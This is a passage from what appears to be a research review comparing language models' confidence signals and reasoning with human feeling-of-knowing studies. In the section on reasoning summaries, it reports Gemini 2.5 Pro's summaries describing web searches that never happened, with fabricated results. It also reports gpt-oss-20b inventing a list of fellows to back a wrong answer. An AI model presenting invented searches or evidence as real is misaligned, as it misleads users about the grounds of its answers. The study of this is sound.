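| Gemini 2.5 Flash | on | 28.6 | 59.3 | 12.1 | 33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | off | 23.0 | 37.5 | 39.5 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | on | 27.8 | 46.0 | 26.2 | 38 |
| GPT-5 mini | minimal | 15.0 | 82.4 | 2.6 | 15 |
| GPT-5 mini | low | 22.1 | 40.6 | 37.3 | 35 |
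| Qwen3-8B | off | 3.8 | 77.1 | 19.1 | 5 |
| Qwen3-8B | on | 3.3 | 30.0 | 66.7 | 10 |

With reasoning on, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about twice as many questions, but its answers were hardly more reliable. The two models at the bottom of the table instead refused many questions they had answered wrongly without reasoning. Depending on the model, reasoning can therefore remove or add the warning that a refusal gives.

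Longer reasoning more often turned refusals into answers. When gpt-oss-20b went from low to high effort, its share of wrong answers on SimpleQA rose by 25 percentage points, and 95% of the new errors were on questions it had declined at low effort. One question asked when the computer scientist John Mylopoulos became a fellow of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. At low effort, the model considered several years, wrote that it was uncertain, and declined to answer. At high effort, it started with similar doubts but then produced an apparently invented list of fellows and became "fairly sure" of the wrong year, 2005.

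The FlagEval team found the same pattern in GPT-5 mini. As reasoning effort increased from low to high, its refusals fell from 32.7% to 9.0% and its wrong answers rose from 7.1% to 26.3%, while its right answers rose only from 60.3% to 64.7%. In the full GPT-5, which was released at the same time, none of these figures changed by more than about two points. None of these studies tested models released in 2026, so current models may have different rates.

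### Summaries in place of traces

A user can notice doubt in a reasoning trace only if the provider shows the trace. The FlagEval team had only summaries of Gemini's reasoning, and its analysis of reasoning on factual questions leaves out GPT-5 and o3. The SelfDoubt study also had only summaries for its three commercial models.

This makes the low Gemini figures in the certainty table hard to interpret. Gemini 2.5 Pro never declined a question and got 18.6% wrong, yet its summaries almost never conflicted with the certainty of its answers. The FlagEval team considers this consistent overconfidence, but the summaries may also have left out doubts that were in the original traces. Only someone with access to those traces could check, by comparing them with the summaries.

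A reasoning summary can omit the model's final answer as well as its doubts. On one word puzzle, Gemini 2.5 Pro's summary ended with a wrong solution, but the model's answer was right and appeared nowhere in the summary. Counting the candidate answers in such a summary would miss the one the model chose.

The summaries also contained false reassurance. In 40.4% of responses to the factual questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro's summary described a web search that had not taken place. For the questions it got wrong, the team checked the supposed search results and found that most were clearly fabricated. Some open models' full traces also described searches that hadn't happened, though less often, so summarising is unlikely to be the only cause. Invented search results are worse for a reader than a missing hedge because they look like evidence.

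Summaries also rule out some of the other methods. Counting hedges would measure the wording of the summary instead of the original trace, and the token probabilities of the original trace would be unavailable.

### When reasoning improves confidence

In some tests, reasoning makes a model's confidence more informative. Many of these results are compatible with the losses described above because the tests measure different things.

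Yao and colleagues measured calibration on TriviaQA, using agreement among ten attempts as the model's confidence. Calibration error fell from 0.146 to 0.120 in a model trained first on examples of reasoning and then by reinforcement learning. It rose in three models that had only one of these two stages, most sharply in Qwen3-14B, where it went from 0.110 to 0.183. The improvement appeared in only one model, and it was in confidence measured by agreement, so it doesn't conflict with a fall in the AUROC of stated confidence.

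Differences between tasks explain other results. For example, Zeng and colleagues found large gains in stated confidence in mathematics but not on SimpleQA.

Turning reasoning on reduced Claude Sonnet 4's refusals in the study by Zhao and colleagues but raised them from 7.7% to 14.7% in the FlagEval team's test. This conflict may not mean much, because the increase amounts to about three of the 39 questions, and Zhao and colleagues had told Claude to use its whole reasoning allowance.

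The conflict over stated confidence on factual questions is more serious. Podolak and Verma found that the AUROC of stated confidence rose with reasoning, while Cheng, Su and colleagues found that it usually fell. Each study tested its models both with and without reasoning. Podolak and Verma used a model trained to reason and told it to keep reassessing its confidence. Cheng, Su and colleagues asked models only to think about the question, and they published no stated-confidence results for the one model they tested that had been trained to reason.

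Zhang, Guo and colleagues tested stated confidence in models trained to reason, and it predicted correctness poorly. On TriviaQA, its AUROC was 0.359 for Qwen3-8B, well below chance, and 0.499 for a distilled DeepSeek model with eight billion parameters. Yoon and colleagues had found 0.782 on the same benchmark for a distilled DeepSeek model four times the size. The smaller DeepSeek model scored between 0.49 and 0.50 on all four benchmarks, perhaps because it stated nearly the same confidence every time. Training to reason is therefore not enough to make stated confidence useful, and model size or the wording of the request may matter more. Giving one model the same factual questions with and without an instruction to assess its confidence would show how much the wording matters.

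## How people judge whether an unrecalled answer is in memory

People who cannot recall a name or a date often still sense whether they know it. A *feeling-of-knowing judgment* is a person's prediction that they will recognise an answer they cannot now recall. In effect, the person is judging whether they learned the answer but cannot retrieve it, or never learned it. Psychologists have measured the accuracy of these judgments since the 1960s. They have also tried to explain how people make them, because someone who cannot recall an answer has no obvious way to check whether it is in memory.

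### Hart's procedure

Most later studies use a method from *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience* (Hart, 1965). People first try to recall the answers to general-knowledge questions, such as the name of the largest planet in the solar system. For each question they miss, they judge whether they would recognise the answer if they saw it. They then take a multiple-choice test on the same questions.

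Hart ran two experiments, with 22 and 16 people. In both, when people could not recall an answer, they could predict fairly well whether they would recognise it. The samples were small, but many later experiments have also found these predictions to be more accurate than chance, though far from perfect.

The recognition test measures what is in memory imperfectly. With four options, a person who never learned the answer will pick it about a quarter of the time by guessing. So even a person who knew exactly what was in their memory would not predict their test results perfectly.

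Researchers also have to decide what counts as missing an answer. *How Do We Know That We Know?* (Koriat, 1993) gives the example of a question about the tiny principality between France and Spain. If a person says Andorra, the experimenter usually moves on, but if they say Liechtenstein, the experimenter asks how likely they are to recognise the right answer, which reveals that Liechtenstein was wrong. Koriat avoided this by asking for this judgment every time, whatever the person had answered. Other researchers ask only when a person gives no answer, so accuracy figures from the two approaches are not directly comparable.

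### Tip-of-the-tongue states and confidence

A *tip-of-the-tongue state* is the feeling of being about to recall a word that one cannot yet produce. It arises without prompting. A *feeling-of-knowing judgment* is a prediction of whether one will recognize the answer later, and researchers can ask for one even when a question brings nothing to mind.

In their classic 1966 study of tip-of-the-tongue states, Brown and McNeill revealed the intended word at the end of each trial and asked people whether it was the one they had been seeking. Those who said no gave their own word if they could recall it by then. The researchers checked any fragments people had reported, such as letters, against the word each person had in mind. This check matters because someone can be on the verge of recalling a word that isn't the answer. Koriat and Lieblich found in 1974 that the accuracy of the fragments differed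 markedly depending on whether the person had been seeking the intended word.

In *Building metamemorial knowledge over time*, Chua and Solinger (2015) compared feelings of knowing, which people rate before answering, with confidence, which they rate afterwards. The 66 participants studied faces superimposed on scenes. When a scene reappeared, they rated their chance of recognising its face, chose among three faces, and then rated their confidence in the choice. The confidence ratings were more accurate, probably because seeing the faces gave people more information. The earlier rating also influenced the later one.

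### Gamma and AUROC

Most studies score the judgments with *gamma*, a rank correlation between −1 and 1. It uses pairs of items in which the person later recognised one and not the other. A pair is concordant if the recognised item had the higher judgment, and discordant if it had the lower one. With *C* concordant and *D* discordant pairs,

$$\gamma = \frac{C-D}{C+D}.$$

Suppose a person judges 80 missed questions, giving half of them a high judgment and half a low one.

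| Judgment | Recognised | Not recognised |
|---|---|---|
| High | 30 | 10 |
| Low | 20 | 20 |

Pairing the 30 recognised items in the top row with the 20 unrecognised items in the bottom row gives 600 concordant pairs. Pairing the other 20 recognised items with the other 10 unrecognised ones gives 200 discordant pairs. Gamma is 400/800, or 0.50.

This calculation ignores ties. There are 50 × 30 = 1,500 pairs in all, and in 700 of them both items had the same judgment. AUROC counts each tie as half, so it comes to (600 + 350)/1,500, or only 0.63. If *t* is the share of pairs that are tied, the conversion is

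$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\gamma\,(1-t)}{2}.$$

Without ties, a gamma of 0.50 would correspond to an AUROC of 0.75. Because gamma ignores ties, it can make coarse judgments look more informative than they are.

Researchers usually calculate gamma for each person and then average the results, so gamma compares different questions answered by the same person. Like AUROC, it does not measure calibration. It is undefined for someone who recognises every item or gives every item the same judgment.

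### Typical accuracy

In *Dissociating Knowing and the Feeling of Knowing*, Koriat (1995) gave 36 students 95 general-knowledge questions. After trying to answer each one, they estimated their chance of picking the right answer from four options, from 25% (a guess) to 100%. Koriat then split each student's judgments into high and low. Students recognised 68.3% of the answers they had given high judgments and 43.1% of the others, much as in the worked example. Gamma averaged 0.49 for all questions and 0.39 for those the students had left blank. If the high and low groups were the same size, these results would correspond to AUROCs of about 0.63 and 0.60.

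Students were also too optimistic. Their high judgments averaged 95.6%, well above the 68.3% they achieved.

*The Relationship between Feelings-of-Knowing and Partial Knowledge for General Knowledge Questions* (Norman, Blakstad and colleagues, 2016) found that judgments about general knowledge were less accurate. Across 25 students and 63 questions, the judgments had an AUROC of only 0.55 for questions the students had failed to answer correctly.

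Judgments about newly learned material also vary in accuracy. In *Stability and consistency of metamemory judgments within a session*, Yeung (2022) had 38 adults learn three sets of 18 face–scene pairs. Hanczakowski, Zawadzka and colleagues (2016) used pairs of unrelated words in *Metamemory in a Familiar Place*. The table compares their results with Koriat's, including those from a 1993 experiment in which students memorised strings of letters.

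| Material | Items included | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (Koriat) | all | gamma 0.49 |
| General knowledge (Koriat) | no answer given | gamma 0.39 |
| General knowledge (Norman and colleagues) | no correct answer given | AUROC 0.55 |
| Letter strings (Koriat) | all | gamma 0.55 |
| Face–scene pairs (Yeung) | all | gamma 0.28 to 0.38 |
| Word pairs (Hanczakowski and colleagues) | no answer given | gamma 0.00 to 0.23 |

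According to Hanczakowski and colleagues, gammas tend to be lower for newly learned material than for general knowledge. The letter strings are an exception, perhaps partly because the students judged every string, including those they had just recalled in full. Gammas also depend on the recognition test. For word pairs, they were at most 0.13 when the test showed only possible answers, and none differed reliably from zero, but they ranged from 0.13 to 0.23 in a second experiment, where the test also showed the cue word again.

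Yeung's participants also rated their confidence after choosing a scene, and these ratings had gammas of 0.43 to 0.60. A newer version of gamma, calculated from the same kind of curve as AUROC, gave lower values for feelings of knowing, at 0.14 to 0.26. People's average judgments were very stable across sets of pairs, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.84, but their gammas correlated at only 0.07 to 0.18. Eighteen items are evidently too few to show who is good at judging their own memory.

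### Direct access to the memory

Hart proposed that people have an internal monitor that detects whether an item is in memory, separately from the process that retrieves it. Koriat compares this monitor to a computer directory, which lists the files on a disk so that a user can check whether a file exists without opening it. Such a monitor would save effort, because a person could stop searching for an answer that isn't in memory and look it up instead. It would also easily explain why people's judgments are accurate.

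If people did read their memory in this way, their judgments should depend on whether the answer is stored, not on how familiar the question sounds or which wrong answers come to mind. Later researchers tested the idea by varying these other influences and checking whether recognition changed along with the judgments.

### Familiarity of the question

Another possibility is that people judge by the question, and assume they know the answer if the question's words seem familiar. *The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics* (Koriat and Levy-Sadot, 2001) reviews the main experiments on this idea.

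In experiments from 1987, Reder had people rate how common certain words were, then put some of those words into general-knowledge questions. People became more likely to say quickly that they could answer those questions, but their recall and recognition of the answers did not improve.

In Reder and Ritter (1992), people saw an arithmetic problem and had to decide quickly whether they could retrieve the answer from memory or would have to calculate it. Seeing 25 + 39 repeatedly made them more likely to say they knew the answers to 25 + 46 and 25 × 39, although they had seen neither problem before. They said they knew the answer more often when they had seen the parts of a problem more often, and this did not depend on whether the answer was in memory. Schunn and colleagues later found that exposure made people more likely to say they knew an answer even when they had too little time to find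 it.

These rapid judgments come before a proper search, so they might differ from judgments made after recall has failed. Metcalfe, Schwartz and Joaquim (1993) tested the second kind. People learned two lists of word pairs, then tried to recall the second word of each pair when given the first as a cue. Reusing cue words from the first list in the second list raised people's judgments about answers they couldn't recall, but reusing answer words did not. If repeating an answer makes it easier to remember, direct access would predict the reverse.

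This experiment does not fully isolate the effect of familiarity. In one version, the repeated cues also led people to produce more answers, both right and wrong, so the judgments may have risen because more came to mind rather than because the cue was familiar.

Studies generally find that making a cue more familiar makes people more confident that they will recognise the answer, without improving their recognition. Hanczakowski and colleagues tested whether an irrelevant background could have the same effect. In their first experiment, 42 students learned 60 word pairs, each printed over a photograph of a landscape, building or animal. They then saw each cue word over its original photograph, a photograph from another pair, or a new one. If they couldn't recall the answer, they typed "blank" and estimated their chance of recognising it among six words. The researchers used the time students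 took to type "blank" as a measure of how long they had searched.

Photographs from other pairs led students to give more wrong answers, probably by bringing other words from the list to mind. The second experiment, with 52 students, therefore added photographs that the students had seen earlier without any words. The table shows the results for answers the students could not recall.

| Experiment and photograph | Average judgment (%) | Search time (seconds) | Gamma | Recognised (%) |
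|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, original | 38.7 | 6.2 | 0.13 | 30 |
| 1, from another pair | 35.4 | 6.0 | 0.00 | 41 |
| 1, new | 30.5 | 5.5 | 0.04 | 35 |
| 2, original | 43.6 | 6.0 | 0.19 | 44 |
| 2, from another pair | 40.1 | 5.8 | 0.23 | 42 |
| 2, seen earlier without words | 45.0 | 5.9 | 0.18 | 40 |
| 2, new | 36.3 | 5.3 | 0.13 | 39 |

A photograph that students had seen only without words gave them no evidence of whether they had learned a particular pair. It still raised their judgments by almost nine points compared with a new photograph and made them search about half a second longer.

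Recognition did not rise with the judgments. In the second experiment, it did not differ reliably between the four kinds of photograph. In the first, it was lowest with the original photograph, which had produced the highest judgments. This may be partly because the original photographs also helped students recall more answers, so the answers that remained may have been harder. Gamma did not differ reliably between conditions in either experiment.

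### The amount of partial information

Koriat proposed that people judge whether an unrecalled answer is in memory by what comes to mind as they search for it, such as a few letters, a related fact, or a memory of where they learned it. The more that comes to mind, and the more easily, the more confident they are that the answer is in memory. They can make this judgment without knowing whether any of what comes to mind is right.

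Earlier experiments had shown that people judge an unrecalled answer more likely to be in memory when they correctly recall more of its letters. But those experiments counted only correct letters, so they didn't show how people could tell that the letters were correct. Koriat counted correct and incorrect letters separately.

Thirty students saw 40 strings of four consonants, such as TLBN, for one second each. They spent 18 seconds naming colours, then reported as many letters as they could remember. They earned a point for each correct letter but lost all their points for that string if they reported a wrong one, which discouraged guessing. They then estimated their chance of recognising the string among eight options.

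| Letters reported, right or wrong | Average judgment (%) | Recognised (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.9 | 11.6 |
| 1 | 20.8 | 53.2 |
| 2 | 40.1 | 51.2 |
| 3 | 63.7 | 69.7 |
| 4 | 87.6 | 90.0 |

Overall, recognition rose with the judgments (gamma = 0.55). The number of letters reported predicted recognition just as well (gamma = 0.58).

Right and wrong letters differed, however, in how they related to recognition. Koriat compared groups of trials with the same number of wrong letters but different numbers of right ones. More right letters went with higher judgments in all 20 comparisons and with better recognition in 17. When the number of right letters was the same, more wrong letters also went with higher judgments in 19 of 20 comparisons, but with worse recognition in 15 of 19. Twice, a student reported the whole previous string instead of the current one, and the judgments averaged 90% even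 though all four letters were wrong.

In Koriat's view, the judgments are accurate only because what people remember is usually correct. In the study, 88.8% of the letters that students reported were right, so judging by the number of letters recalled worked well. Because wrong letters were rare, some of the comparisons involving them rest on very few trials.

Research on tip-of-the-tongue states offers some support for this account. Koriat and Lieblich found in 1977 that certain word definitions consistently produced these states in different people. Definitions that contained redundant information, or that roughly fitted several other words, inflated the feeling of knowing without making the word easier to recall. In a 1997 study by Schwartz and Smith, people who learned the names of imaginary animals reported more tip-of-the-tongue states for animals they had seen pictured. Learning about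 an animal's diet and size had no such effect, so some kinds of partial information may matter more than others.

### Does the accuracy of partial information matter?

Norman and colleagues suspected that reporting letters first might have influenced Koriat's students, who could have counted what they had written, so the researchers reversed the order. Students had ten seconds to answer a general-knowledge question, then rated their feeling of knowing from 1 to 10, and only then wrote down up to six related facts. For a question about the lead actor in the television series *Frasier*, correct partial knowledge included "balding" and the fact that the actor also appeared in *Cheers*. The students then took a four-option recognition test.

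Judgments rose weakly with both kinds of partial knowledge, with an average correlation of 0.22 for correct facts and 0.14 for wrong ones. Beyond the first fact, judgments kept rising with additional correct facts (correlation 0.18) but not with additional wrong ones (0.01). This conflicts with Koriat's claim that right and wrong information count equally. It suggests that people have some sense of which facts are right, though a single wrong fact still seemed to raise their judgments.

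Students had listed more correct facts per question for answers they later recognised than for answers they did not recognise (0.61 against 0.45), and fewer wrong facts (0.41 against 0.55).

The judgments predicted recognition only when students could report something correct (AUROC 0.59). When they could not, AUROC was 0.51, no better than chance. If the judgments came from direct access to memory, they should predict recognition in both cases. But students may not have written down everything that came to mind, and the two raters who scored the facts initially agreed on the number of correct ones in only 73.5% of cases.

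### Familiarity first, partial information second

Familiarity and partial information are hard to separate because a familiar question usually brings more to mind. Koriat and Levy-Sadot proposed that familiarity acts first, affecting the judgment almost at once and determining whether people search their memory at all. If they do search, the amount that comes to mind can further raise their confidence that the answer is in memory.

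Two questions put to Israeli students illustrate this. When asked which US state Yale University is in, no one gave the right answer, but about 42% gave a wrong one, naming nine different states. Those who gave no answer put their chance of recognising the right state at 45% on average, but only 8% recognised it. Another group was asked the same question about the College of William and Mary. They gave no answers and had little feeling of knowing. Both questions had the same possible answers, but only the more familiar name, Yale, seems to have prompted students to search through them.

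To test the idea, the researchers wrote sets of four questions that varied both factors. One set asked who composed and who choreographed *Swan Lake*, a familiar ballet, and *The Legend of Joseph*, an unfamiliar one. People can name more composers than choreographers, so the composer questions should bring more possible answers to mind. In a preliminary study, people listed an average of about seven members for the larger categories and two for the smaller ones.

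Forty students tried to answer the questions and then judged their chance of picking the right answer from four options. Judgments averaged 49% for familiar subjects and 33% for unfamiliar ones. They averaged 45% for large categories and 38% for small ones, and category size mattered mainly when the subject was familiar. The same pattern appeared in eight sets of questions for which nobody had recalled a right answer, so direct access to the answers is unlikely to explain it.

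Recognition did not follow the judgments. It averaged 27.6%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and was no higher for familiar subjects. For unfamiliar subjects, recognition was lower with large categories than with small ones (20.8% against 32.4%), although judgments were slightly higher with large categories. These questions were exceptionally hard, so the experiment is better evidence of what influences the judgments than of how accurate they normally are.

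The evidence for the proposed sequence is weaker. In a second experiment, 60 students saw similar questions and chose which ones would count towards their score in a later two-option test. Half had to choose within four seconds, and the other half waited ten. Category size clearly affected the choices of both groups, but it should have had little effect on the quick choices if familiarity comes first.

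| Percentage of questions chosen | Quick choice | After ten seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar subject | 60.3 | 69.5 |
| Unfamiliar subject | 21.9 | 27.9 |
| Large category | 47.6 | 57.0 |
| Small category | 34.6 | 40.4 |

Category size again mattered more for familiar subjects after the delay. This pattern was not significant in the quick choices, but the difference between the two conditions was not significant either. Four seconds may have been long enough for students to begin a search.

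Response times partly supported the theory. Students accepted questions about familiar subjects faster than those about unfamiliar ones (2.14 seconds versus 2.39). They took longer to reject questions with large categories than those with small ones (2.30 seconds versus 2.11), as they might if they were considering possible answers. Recognition was again close to chance, at 44.9%, and neither familiarity nor category size affected it.

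### Questions that most people get wrong

If people judge by how much comes to mind, their judgments should fail on questions that mostly bring wrong answers to mind. Koriat tested this with the 95 general-knowledge questions from 1995. Fourteen students named someone as the first Roman emperor, but none said Augustus. Only six students gave an original surname for Bob Dylan, but all correctly said Zimmerman. The answers were mostly right for 52 questions and mostly wrong for 37. Koriat left out the other six, which were evenly split.

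For questions that drew mostly right answers, recognition rose with students' estimates of their chance of recognising the answer (gamma = 0.69). For questions that drew mostly wrong answers, the estimates did not predict recognition (gamma = −0.05). When students gave high estimates for these questions, the estimates averaged 94.3%, but students recognised only 30.5% of the answers, little better than guessing.

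This result could be circular, since the students' own wrong answers helped decide which questions counted as mostly wrong. Koriat therefore repeated the analysis using only the questions each student had left blank. Gamma was 0.50 for the questions others mostly got right and again −0.05 for those others mostly got wrong. Other people's mistakes could therefore predict when a student's feeling of knowing would mislead, even if the student gave no answer.

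In a second experiment, 30 new students had only five seconds to judge each question, and the recognition test had two options. Koriat used one set of questions that drew mostly right answers, one that drew mostly wrong answers, and one that very few people tried to answer. He chose the first two sets so that similar numbers of people had tried to answer each. The results below exclude the few questions that students answered within the five seconds.

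| Answers that people usually give | Average judgment (%) | Recognised (%) | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly right | 76.1 | 73.3 | 0.31 |
| Mostly wrong | 76.4 | 43.9 | −0.18 |
| Hardly any | 58.7 | 45.1 | 0.02 |

Students felt equally sure about the first two kinds of question, although they did far better on one than on the other. When few answers came to mind, they felt much less sure but recognised about as many answers as on the misleading questions. Within the misleading questions, recognition fell as judgments rose. Across all three kinds of question, gamma was only 0.15, so a study's reported accuracy depends heavily on its mix of questions.

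The negative gamma also depends on how Koriat built the test. The wrong option for each misleading question was usually the most common wrong answer from the first experiment. A student with that answer in mind would feel sure and then choose it. With different options, the same student might have picked the right answer by elimination.

People have some sense of whether the answer they recall is right. In the first experiment, judgments averaged 94.8% after a right answer, 84.2% after a wrong one and 59.1% after none. Koriat suggests that right answers come to mind more easily, and that people respond to this ease without direct access to whether the answer is right. But the gap between a wrong answer and no answer was more than twice the gap between a right answer and a wrong one.

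Studies conflict on whether competing possibilities lower the feeling of knowing. Koriat compared misleading questions that had produced three or fewer different wrong answers with those that had produced four or more. The quick judgments averaged 77.5% and 78.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. This evidence is indirect, because Koriat counted the different answers given by a group, and one person may have thought of only one of them. The higher judgments for large categories in the study by Koriat and Levy-Sadot also suggest that extra possibilities don't lower the feeling of knowing. But when Schreiber and Nelson tested memorised word lists, cues linked to more words received lower judgments. Differences in procedure may explain the conflict.

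## Where model signals resemble feelings of knowing, and where they do not

A feeling of knowing predicts whether a person will recognise an answer they failed to recall, while most model signals predict whether an answer will be wrong. A signal could predict wrong answers perfectly without indicating whether the model would recognise the right one.

### A matching test for models

To compare the two fairly, researchers would have to put a model through Hart's procedure. The model first answers a set of factual questions, and the researchers keep only those it gets wrong or declines to answer. They record the signal for each of these questions before showing the model any options. They might ask the model how likely it is to pick the right answer from four options, or read its activations. Finally, the model answers the same questions in multiple-choice form, in a new conversation that doesn't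 include its first answer. A signal that resembles a feeling of knowing should be stronger for the questions the model now gets right.

This test can rank signals differently from the usual one. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right. Of the 40 it misses, it would recognise the correct answer to 24 but not to the other 16. One detector flags all 40 misses, and another flags only those 16.

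| Detector | AUROC for wrong answers | AUROC for recognition among the misses |
|---|---|---|
| Flags all 40 misses | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Flags only the 16 unrecognised answers | 0.70 | 1.00 |

If recognition is a fair guide to what the model has stored, the second detector would be more useful for deciding whether to let a model keep reasoning or have it use a search engine, even though it looks mediocre by the usual measure.

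The wrong options would need to be chosen carefully, because if they include the model's own wrong answer, the model may choose it again. Researchers should also repeat each question with the options in different orders to limit the effect of lucky guesses. WikiProfile would be a convenient starting point, since it has open and multiple-choice versions of the same questions.

### Recognition without production

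The test assumes that models can recognise some answers they fail to produce. The most direct evidence comes from Sok and colleagues, who adapted experiments in which hearing a word's first sound helps people in a tip-of-the-tongue state recall the word. They had 16 models answer questions without a reasoning trace, then gave them the same questions with the first token of the right answer already written. For the question "Which city hosted the 1900 Olympics?", for example, the model might have to continue from "P".

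The English questions came from TriviaQA, NQ-Open and WebQuestions, another set of real search queries. The researchers excluded one-token answers from their main results because the cue would reveal the whole answer. The table shows five of the 16 models.

| Model | Wrong without the cue (%) | Errors the cue corrected (%) | Right answers the cue spoiled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 94 | 21.6 | 37.2 |
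| Llama 3.2 3B | 48 | 48.6 | 8.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 33 | 44.6 | 4.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 32 | 44.5 | 4.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25 | 46.7 | 4.2 |

The cue corrected 40–49% of errors in every model except the three least accurate. Larger models made fewer errors, but the cue corrected about the same share of them. The cue also raised every model's accuracy in all seven languages of a second benchmark.

The gain depended on which token the model received. A random first token lowered accuracy by 22.7 percentage points on average. In two Llama models, a plausible but wrong first token lowered it by 7 to 15 points.

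One objection is that the right first token is itself a hint. Someone who has no idea where the 1900 Olympics took place could still guess Paris from "P". In English, the first token averages three to four characters, so it usually reveals more than a first sound would.

Sok and colleagues tested this objection in several ways, first by checking whether the models could reach the same answers without the cue. They sampled 16 attempts with step-by-step reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B got at least one attempt right for 77% of the errors that the cue had corrected, compared with 59% of all its errors. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the figures were 62% and 47%. The cue therefore tends to work on facts that the model can sometimes reach by itself. But questions with few plausible answers could produce the same overlap, since they are easier to guess both with and without a cue.

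A stricter control compared right and wrong starts directly. The researchers took questions for which none of the model's likely first tokens could begin the right answer, and paired those that asked for the same type of answer, such as a place. They tried each question with the first token of its own right answer and with the first token of its partner's, so every token was the right start for one question and the wrong start for another. This cancelled out the effect of tokens that are easy to continue whatever the question, such as "Leon", which leads naturally to "Leonardo". The main results cover only questions for which the model had given both starts a similar probability.

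All four models in this test continued the right start more confidently than the wrong one in most cases, from 60% for Gemma 3 12B to 67% for Llama 3.1 8B, where chance is 50%. This suggests the cue was more than a hint, because a hint alone should leave a model equally confident in both continuations. For the Llama model, choosing the more confident continuation gave the right answer 25.3% of the time, compared with 30.1% when always using the right start and 15.3% with no cue.

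This preference was usually too weak to correct the model's mistake. The researchers had Llama 3.1 8B answer each question 36 times, starting once with each letter and digit. When the model's own first character was wrong, the right character led to a more confident continuation than the typical alternative in 82.7% of cases, but to a more confident one than the model's own choice in only 39.9%. At least one of the 36 attempts was right for 64.2% of questions, but choosing among them by the model's probabilities raised accuracy only from 50.0% to 52.2%.

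Koriat's misleading questions raised the same problem for people, so anyone running a comparable test on a model should report recognition both with and without the model's own wrong answer among the options.

Sok and colleagues measured recognition but did not try to predict it. Entropy at the first token predicted whether the original answer was right, with an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.83 across the 16 models, but they did not test whether it could also predict which errors the cue would correct.

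### Naming failure in small models

*Before the Word* separates naming failures where a model has some knowledge of the word from those where it has none. Three small models had to name 200 objects from descriptions. A second test gave them each name with four descriptions, including one of a similar object, and used their probabilities to determine which description they favoured.

| Model | Named the object | Failed, but chose the right description | Failed both tests | Unclear |
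|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B | 30 | 65 | 27 | 78 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 148 | 33 | 5 | 14 |
| Phi-3-mini | 138 | 39 | 6 | 17 |

With unclear cases excluded, the models chose the right description for 71% to 87% of the objects they couldn't name. This resembles a person who knows what a thing is but can't think of the word. The second test differs slightly from the recognition that a feeling of knowing predicts, because it supplied the name and asked for the meaning.

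The original plan was to compare activations in failures with this knowledge and failures without it, which could have revealed an internal counterpart to a feeling of knowing. But two of the models failed both tests on only five or six objects, so the study instead compared the objects in the table's second group with objects the models had named.

The activations still contained some information about the missing names. Copying the activations from an object's description into a new prompt made the right name more probable than copying them from an unrelated description did. This advantage was 1.5 to 2.5 nats smaller for unnamed objects than for similar named ones, a factor of roughly 5 to 12 in probability. A second measure, which compared the description's activations with those for the name, showed no clear difference between the two groups.

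The study also tested whether a description and its paraphrase produced similar activations. In Phi-3-mini, they were about as similar for unnamed objects as for named ones. In SmolLM2, they seemed less similar for unnamed objects, but that result did not hold up in further checks. Qwen had too few matched pairs to draw a conclusion. With only 30 to 34 pairs in the two main models, it's hard to say whether a model's representation of an object usually stays intact when it fails to name the object.

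### Familiar subjects and confidence

A familiar question can raise people's feeling of knowing without improving their recognition. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) provides some evidence on whether models' stated confidence also depends on familiarity. It used 200 PopQA questions, half about the subjects with the most Wikipedia page views and half about those with the fewest. Eight models, including versions of the same model with and without reasoning, received each question with a document that gave a wrong answer. They wrote out their reasoning, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and then answered.

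Across all the questions, confidence correlated with fame (0.305), entirely because models tended to rate their confidence 5 for famous subjects and 3 for obscure ones. Among obscure subjects, confidence was unrelated to fame (−0.005). Confidence was weakly related to whether the model had known the fact before it saw the document (0.134), which accounts for only about 2% of the variation.

GPT-4o's confidence correlated more strongly with fame (0.312) than with actual knowledge (0.211), while Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence without extended reasoning correlated about equally with both (0.384 and 0.387). The fame and knowledge figures are different kinds of correlation, so small gaps between them mean little.

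A correlation with fame isn't necessarily a mistake, since models generally know more about famous subjects. The human experiments changed only how familiar a question seemed, but Jeripity Venkata compared different subjects, which separates familiarity from knowledge less cleanly. Obscure subjects may also have shown no relation just because they differed too little in fame. The model experiment closest to the human ones is Ferrando and colleagues' activation of a feature for known names.

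The document also makes the confidence ratings harder to interpret. A rating of 2 might reflect uncertainty about the recalled answer or about which source was right. In one condition, the models had to answer only from the document, so their confidence had little to do with recall. Including those ratings may have weakened the correlation between confidence and actual knowledge.

The reasoning also loosely parallels Koriat's theory that people judge whether they know something by how much comes to mind. In 71 cases, a model gave opposite answers to the same question under different instructions, but its reasoning was nearly as similar as when the answers agreed (0.784 against 0.817, where 1 is the maximum). For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 twice recalled that Tsutomu Seki was a Japanese astronomer, a co-discoverer of Comet Ikeya–Seki and a guitar teacher. It accepted the document's claim that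 he was a politician the first time and rejected it the second, with a confidence of 4 both times. The amount it recalled about Seki may have affected its confidence more than whether those facts settled the question, but one example can't establish that.

### Judgments before solving

People sometimes judge whether they know an answer before they properly search their memory, as in Reder and Ritter's experiment with sums. Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026) asked nine models for a similar judgment in *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*. Before solving a problem, each model gave a number from 0 to 1 for whether it felt it knew the answer, under instructions not to work anything out.

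The researchers call this number a feeling of knowing, although it doesn't follow a failed recall. They call a second score, given after the answer, a "judgment of learning". Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) explain in *Metacognition in LLMs* that in psychology this term means a prediction about one's later memory. The second score is therefore better described as confidence in an answer.

The table gives the AUROC of both scores for seven of the models, on 100 problems that involved text, code or images.

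| Model | Score before solving | Score after answering |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.818 | 0.737 |
| Trinity | 0.813 | 0.772 |
| GPT-OSS | 0.764 | 0.873 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.751 | 0.829 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.718 | 0.756 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.661 | 0.762 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.534 | 0.655 |

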